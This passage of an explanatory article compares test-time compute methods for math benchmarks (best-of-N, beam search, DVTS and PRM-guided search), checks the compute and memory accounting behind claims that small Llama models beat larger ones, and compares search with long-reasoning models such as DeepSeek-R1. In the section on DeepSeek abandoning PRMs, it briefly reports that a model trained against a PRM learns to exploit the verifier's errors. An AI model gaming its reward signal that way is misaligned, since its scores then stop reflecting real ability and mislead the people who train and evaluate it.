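The strength of the policy model probably matters more. When Puri and colleagues held the PRM and the budget constant, DVTS beat weighted best-of-N by 5.0 points with Llama 1B and 6.7 with Llama 8B, but by only 0.6 and 0.8 with the two Qwen models. Qwen2.5-Math 7B, the model Cinquin and colleagues used, already solves about 80% of MATH-500 in one attempt, so most of the benchmark is easy for it. Both DeepMind and Hugging Face found that beam search did not help on easy problems. Llama 1B solves fewer than a third of the benchmark in one attempt, leaving many more problems where search can find a solution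 the model would otherwise rarely write.

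## Choosing a method by difficulty and comparing small models with large ones

Best-of-N, beam search and DVTS each did best somewhere in Hugging Face's results for Llama 1B, depending on the difficulty of the problem and the budget. Compute-optimal scaling switches between them. Snell and colleagues defined it with a formula that Hugging Face repeats, written here in slightly simpler notation:

θ*(q, N) = argmax over θ of E[1(y = y*(q))], with y drawn from Target(θ, N, q).

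In this formula, q is the question, N is the generation budget, and θ is a method with its settings, such as beam search with M = 4. Target(θ, N, q) is the distribution of the model's answers to q under that method and budget. One answer drawn from it is y, and the correct answer is y*(q). The term 1(y = y*(q)) is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise, so its average, E, is the probability of a correct answer. The argmax is the θ that makes this probability highest.

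Taken literally, the formula means choosing a method separately for every question. Estimating the probabilities would require running every method many times and already knowing the correct answer, which would make searching for it unnecessary. DeepMind's approximation is to choose one method for each difficulty level and budget.

Hugging Face assigned the levels by pass@1, the chance that a single sampled solution is correct. If c of n sampled solutions are correct, the estimated chance that at least one of k is correct is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For k = 1 this reduces to c/n. The team then measured every method at each level and budget and kept the best score. Because the levels are equal in size, the accuracy of the combined strategy is

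A(N) = (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)/5,

where each term is the highest accuracy that any method reached at that level with budget N. Hugging Face's example of a good choice is best-of-N for simpler problems at low budgets and beam search for harder ones. That fits poorly with its own finding that beam search was best at small N across the levels.

With this strategy and a large enough budget, Llama 1B scored higher on MATH-500 than Llama 8B, and Llama 3B scored higher than Llama 70B, a model 22 times its size. The larger models answered each problem once.

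### How the selection can raise the score

DeepMind used cross-validation to keep lucky choices of method from inflating its scores. Hugging Face describes no cross-validation or held-out questions, so its compute-optimal curve is probably a little too high. For example, if three methods are equally good at one difficulty level, and their measured accuracies have independent, roughly normal errors with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the highest of the three will be about 2.5 points too high on average. Averaging over five levels doesn't remove the bias, because the bias raises the score at every level.

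The 1B result does not depend on this selection, because beam search alone matched Llama 8B at N = 32. The 3B result is less certain. One reader of the post noted that the 3B model barely beat the 70B model at N = 256, and a bias of a point or two might explain a lead that small.

The difficulty levels also depend on the correct answers. In *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, Emadi (2026) reviews how far results like these can guide compute allocation and repeatedly finds experiments that use information a deployed system wouldn't have.

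Emadi gives a simple test for comparisons that leave out some of the compute used. A reported saving holds only if the omitted compute for the more efficient option exceeds that for the other option by no more than the saving. In DeepMind's example, the compute-optimal strategy used 16 generations to nearly match best-of-N with 64, a saving of 48. Predicting a question's difficulty without its answer takes 2,048 generations, so the saving would hold only if the difficulty could be estimated with far less compute.

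In *LATTS*, Uscidda, Trager and colleagues (2025) give harder steps more computation without first estimating difficulty. The policy model writes one step, and the search accepts it with a probability equal to its PRM score. If the search rejects the step, the policy model writes another. When the candidates for a step have an average score of 0.25, the search needs four attempts on average, compared with about 1.1 when the average score is 0.9. After 32 rejections, the search switches to another rule, such as returning to the previous step.

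On MATH-500, with Llama 1B and a 7B Qwen PRM, this method matched the best accuracy of beam search while generating about one-fiftieth as many tokens. This count includes only the policy model's tokens, but every attempt also requires a call to the PRM.

### Counting the computation

The reader who commented on the 3B result also estimated its cost. Each token passes once through the 3B policy model and once through the 8B verifier, and the computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. At N = 256, the cost relative to a single 70B answer is therefore 256 × (3 + 8)/70, or about 40. The same arithmetic for both comparisons, with two bytes per parameter, gives:

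| Small system | Larger rival | Computation at N = 256, relative to one answer from the rival | Memory for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B with 8B verifier | 8B | 288 times | 18 GB against 16 GB |
| 3B with 8B verifier | 70B | 40 times | 22 GB against 140 GB |

The reader objected that an 8B verifier makes "1B beats 8B" an uneven comparison. The verifier is a fine-tuned copy of the same 8B model that the 1B model is compared with. At N = 32, where beam search matched the 8B model, the 1B model and its verifier together still used about 36 times as much computation, and the verifier accounted for eight ninths of it. Snell and colleagues could account for their verifier's computation by doubling the policy model's count, because the two models were the same size. For Llama 1B with an 8B verifier, the count has to be multiplied by nine.

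Memory may matter more than computation. Hugging Face recommends scaling test-time compute especially where the available hardware cannot run a larger model. A single data-centre GPU with 40 GB of memory can hold the 3B model and its verifier, but not the 70B model at 16-bit precision. This is a good reason to use the 3B system if the user can wait for the answer. The same reason doesn't apply to the 1B system, which needs more memory than the larger model it is compared with.

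Besides its weights, Llama 3B stores about 115 KB of intermediate results in memory for every token it writes. If all 256 solutions reached the study's limit of 2,048 tokens and the GPU held them at once, these results would take up about 60 GB. At 400 tokens per solution, they would take up about 12 GB. A smaller GPU can process the solutions in batches, which takes longer.

The estimate of 40 assumes that every solution is as long as the 70B model's answer and that the verifier reads each token only once. It is also a poor guide to running time. A GPU can load a model's weights once and use them for many solutions in parallel, so 256 solutions take far less than 256 times as long as one.

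However, each solution has its own stored results, which the GPU must read again for every new token. *Kinetics* (2025), a study of test-time scaling that accounts for memory access as well as arithmetic, found that counting only FLOPs overestimates the efficiency of small models. For models below 14B parameters, it found that using extra compute to run a larger model worked better than using it to make more attempts.

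### Running time and the verifier's share

Paniego timed the three methods at N = 8 on the polar-coordinates problem:

| Method | Time | Tokens in the returned solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 3.54 s | 3,087 |
| Beam search | 10.06 s | 2,049 |
| DVTS | 8.46 s | 2,544 |

Beam search was the slowest method, although the tutorial's text describes DVTS as the slowest. Beam search took 2.8 times as long as best-of-N and returned a third fewer tokens. The token counts exclude discarded steps, so they understate how much text beam search and DVTS generated. Both methods also have to wait for the PRM after every step. Paniego ran each method once on one problem, so the difference between beam search and DVTS may be chance.

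An independent rerun in December 2024 plotted accuracy against total FLOPs for Qwen2.5 models of several sizes. The total for majority voting was the FLOPs for reading the prompt plus N times the FLOPs for writing a solution. Weighted best-of-N added N times the FLOPs for running the PRM, which made majority voting slightly more compute-efficient in some cases. Extra samples helped the smaller models most, but the gains steadily shrank, and a suitable larger model could be more accurate with the same computation or less. The rerun did not include beam search, so its results cover choosing among complete solutions but not step-by-step search.

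Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, measured running times for step-by-step search and found that verification takes up a growing share. Much of this checking appears redundant. With an 8B Llama PRM, more than half of the score changes over two steps were smaller than 1% of the score range. They therefore tested a search that calls the verifier only every g steps, and estimated its cost in FLOPs as

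2 × B₁ × (L/g) × [T × (g − 1 + B₂) × P_g + α × B₂ × P_v].

The search keeps B₁ partial solutions and generates B₂ continuations of each. L is the number of steps in a solution, T is the number of tokens per step, and P_g and P_v are the parameter counts of the generator and the verifier. The factor α depends on how the verifier processes text. For ordinary beam search, g is 1. If the verifier also processes each new step only once, α is about T, and the verifier uses P_v/P_g times as much compute as the generator. In the Hugging Face study, that ratio is 8 for the 1B model and about 2.7 for the 3B model.

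Checking less often worked well for a strong generator. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math 7B reached about 88% with a check every three steps. Checking every step gave 87.5% and took about four times the computation. For Llama 3B, one of Hugging Face's two policy models, checking every step gave the best peak accuracy on MATH-500. The weaker model seems to need frequent checks, which increase the computation that search requires.

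### Better verifiers and larger claims

Hugging Face used one verifier throughout, an RLHFlow PRM. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, by Runze Liu and colleagues (February 2025), tests seven PRMs with policy models from 0.5B to 72B. With Llama 3.1 8B, searches guided by RLHFlow's PRMs did relatively poorly on MATH-500, sometimes worse than majority voting. Searches with the Skywork and Qwen PRMs improved substantially with more compute. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to PRMs scoring solutions unlike those they were trained on. Hugging Face's success with an RLHFlow PRM and Llama 1B therefore may not carry over to a stronger policy model.

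The choice of PRM also affects how much text a search generates. At the same N, searches with RLHFlow's DeepSeek-trained PRM generated nearly twice as many tokens as those with its Mistral-trained PRM. In one example, the task was to find the least positive multiple of 30 written only with the digits 0 and 2. Beam search with the Mistral-trained PRM used 890 tokens and gave 660, which is wrong because it contains a 6. With the DeepSeek-trained PRM, it used 2,419 tokens and gave the correct answer, 2220. Each PRM gave its final answer a score of 0.81.

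Liu and colleagues also changed the difficulty levels. Five equal groups work badly for a strong model because most of them would contain easy problems. Qwen2.5 72B, for example, solves 76.2% of MATH-500 problems more than 80% of the time. They called a problem easy if the model solves it at least half the time, hard if it does so less than 10% of the time, and medium otherwise. For policy models under 7B, best-of-N was better on easy problems and beam search on harder ones, much as Hugging Face had found. For the 72B model, best-of-N was best at every level.

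With the PRM chosen as well as the method, Llama 1B scored 66.2% on MATH-500, compared with 65.2% for a single attempt by Llama 70B. The difference is five questions out of 500, too few to establish which system is better. The 1B model also relied on Qwen2.5 32B to extract its final answers, because some were not in the required box. Llama 8B scored 66.4% with plain majority voting, which uses no verifier, and 80.6% with the best search method and PRM.

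The comparison in the paper's title needed a budget of 512. Llama 1B scored 72.2% on MATH-500 at that budget, compared with 71.4% for Llama 405B. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 harder competition problems, it scored only 10.0%, compared with 23.3% for the 405B model. Llama 3B beat the 405B model on both benchmarks. It led clearly on MATH-500, although the paper gives its score as 75.6% in one place and 78.2% in another. On AIME, it solved 9 problems and the 405B model solved 7.

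Liu and colleagues also report that the 3B system used fewer FLOPs to answer than the 405B model, 3.07 × 10¹⁷ against 4.25 × 10¹⁷. The first figure appears to leave out the PRM. It equals the cost of the policy model alone if each solution is 400 tokens long:

2 × (3 × 10⁹ parameters) × 400 tokens × 256 solutions × 500 problems ≈ 3.07 × 10¹⁷.

A 7B PRM that processed every token once would add about 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs and bring the total to 2.4 times the 405B model's figure. The 405B figure corresponds to about 1,050 tokens per answer on the same 500 problems. If the 405B model's answers were 400 tokens long, like the 3B policy model's, the 3B model would need nearly twice as much computation as the larger model even without a PRM.

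The paper's larger claimed reduction, 100- to 1,000-fold in total FLOPs, comes almost entirely from training, so it does not apply to users of finished models.

### Models trained to reason at length

By early 2025, developers could also use test-time compute by training a model to write one long solution in which it checks its work and tries other approaches. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes such a model, R1, and several smaller ones that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning existing models on R1's solutions. R1 solved 97.3% of MATH-500 in a single attempt.

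Liu and colleagues compared one of these smaller models with search at the same size:

| 7B policy model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, single attempt | 76.8% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5, search with 7B PRM | 88.0% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5, search with 72B PRM | 91.0% | 36.7% |
| Fine-tuned on R1's solutions, single attempt | 92.4% | 63.3% |

Search nearly matched the fine-tuned model on MATH-500 but fell well short of it on AIME, even with a verifier ten times the size of the policy model. DeepSeek reports a lower AIME score for the fine-tuned model, 55.5%, but that is still almost 19 points above search.

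Long reasoning also uses a lot of test-time compute. On problems from 2024 competitions, DeepSeek found that R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o, which was not trained for long reasoning, wrote 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. Majority voting over 16 GPT-4o solutions used more tokens than R1 but barely raised the score. On AIME 2024, majority voting over 64 solutions only raised GPT-4o's score from 9.3% to 13.4%, while R1 scored 79.8% in one attempt.

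DeepSeek's explanation is that independent samples cannot build on one another, whereas a model writing one long solution can correct its earlier mistakes. GPT-4o and R1 also differ in other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of long reasoning. DeepSeek-V3, which scored 39.2% on AIME 2024, is a closer match because it has the same base model as R1.

DeepSeek had also tried PRMs and tree search while developing R1, and gave three reasons for abandoning PRMs. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labeling does not scale. Third, a model trained against a PRM learns to exploit the PRM's errors, and retraining the PRM takes additional resources.

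DeepSeek tried Monte Carlo tree search, which the Go program AlphaGo also used, with a second model to estimate the value of each partial answer. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, so the team limited how far each branch could expand, but this limit could leave the search stuck on poor solutions. The team also struggled to train a reliable value model.

These failures involved using PRMs and search to train a model. DeepSeek acknowledged that a PRM ranks finished solutions well and can help guide a search, which is how Hugging Face used one.

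Sampling can also improve a model that already reasons at length. Majority voting over 64 solutions raised the fine-tuned 7B model from 55.5% to 83.3% on AIME 2024. Liu and colleagues reported the same 83.3% for this model when they used search with a PRM, so the PRM had no visible advantage over voting on these 30 problems.

*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared methods across eight open models, six of them trained to reason, on AIME and a set of graduate-level science questions. No method was best in every case. On AIME 2024, R1 scored 86.7% when the method favoured the solutions that finished first, slightly more than with majority voting. Qwen3 32B scored only 40.0% with the same method, compared with 90.0% with majority voting.

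Agarwal and colleagues recommended majority voting for every type of model when compute is plentiful, on both easy and hard problems. Using a larger beam either didn't improve beam search or made it less accurate. However, their beam search was guided by the model's own token probabilities, and they didn't test PRMs. Their results are therefore evidence against using difficulty to choose between voting and filtering by length, but they don't apply to Hugging Face's choice between best-of-N and PRM-guided search.
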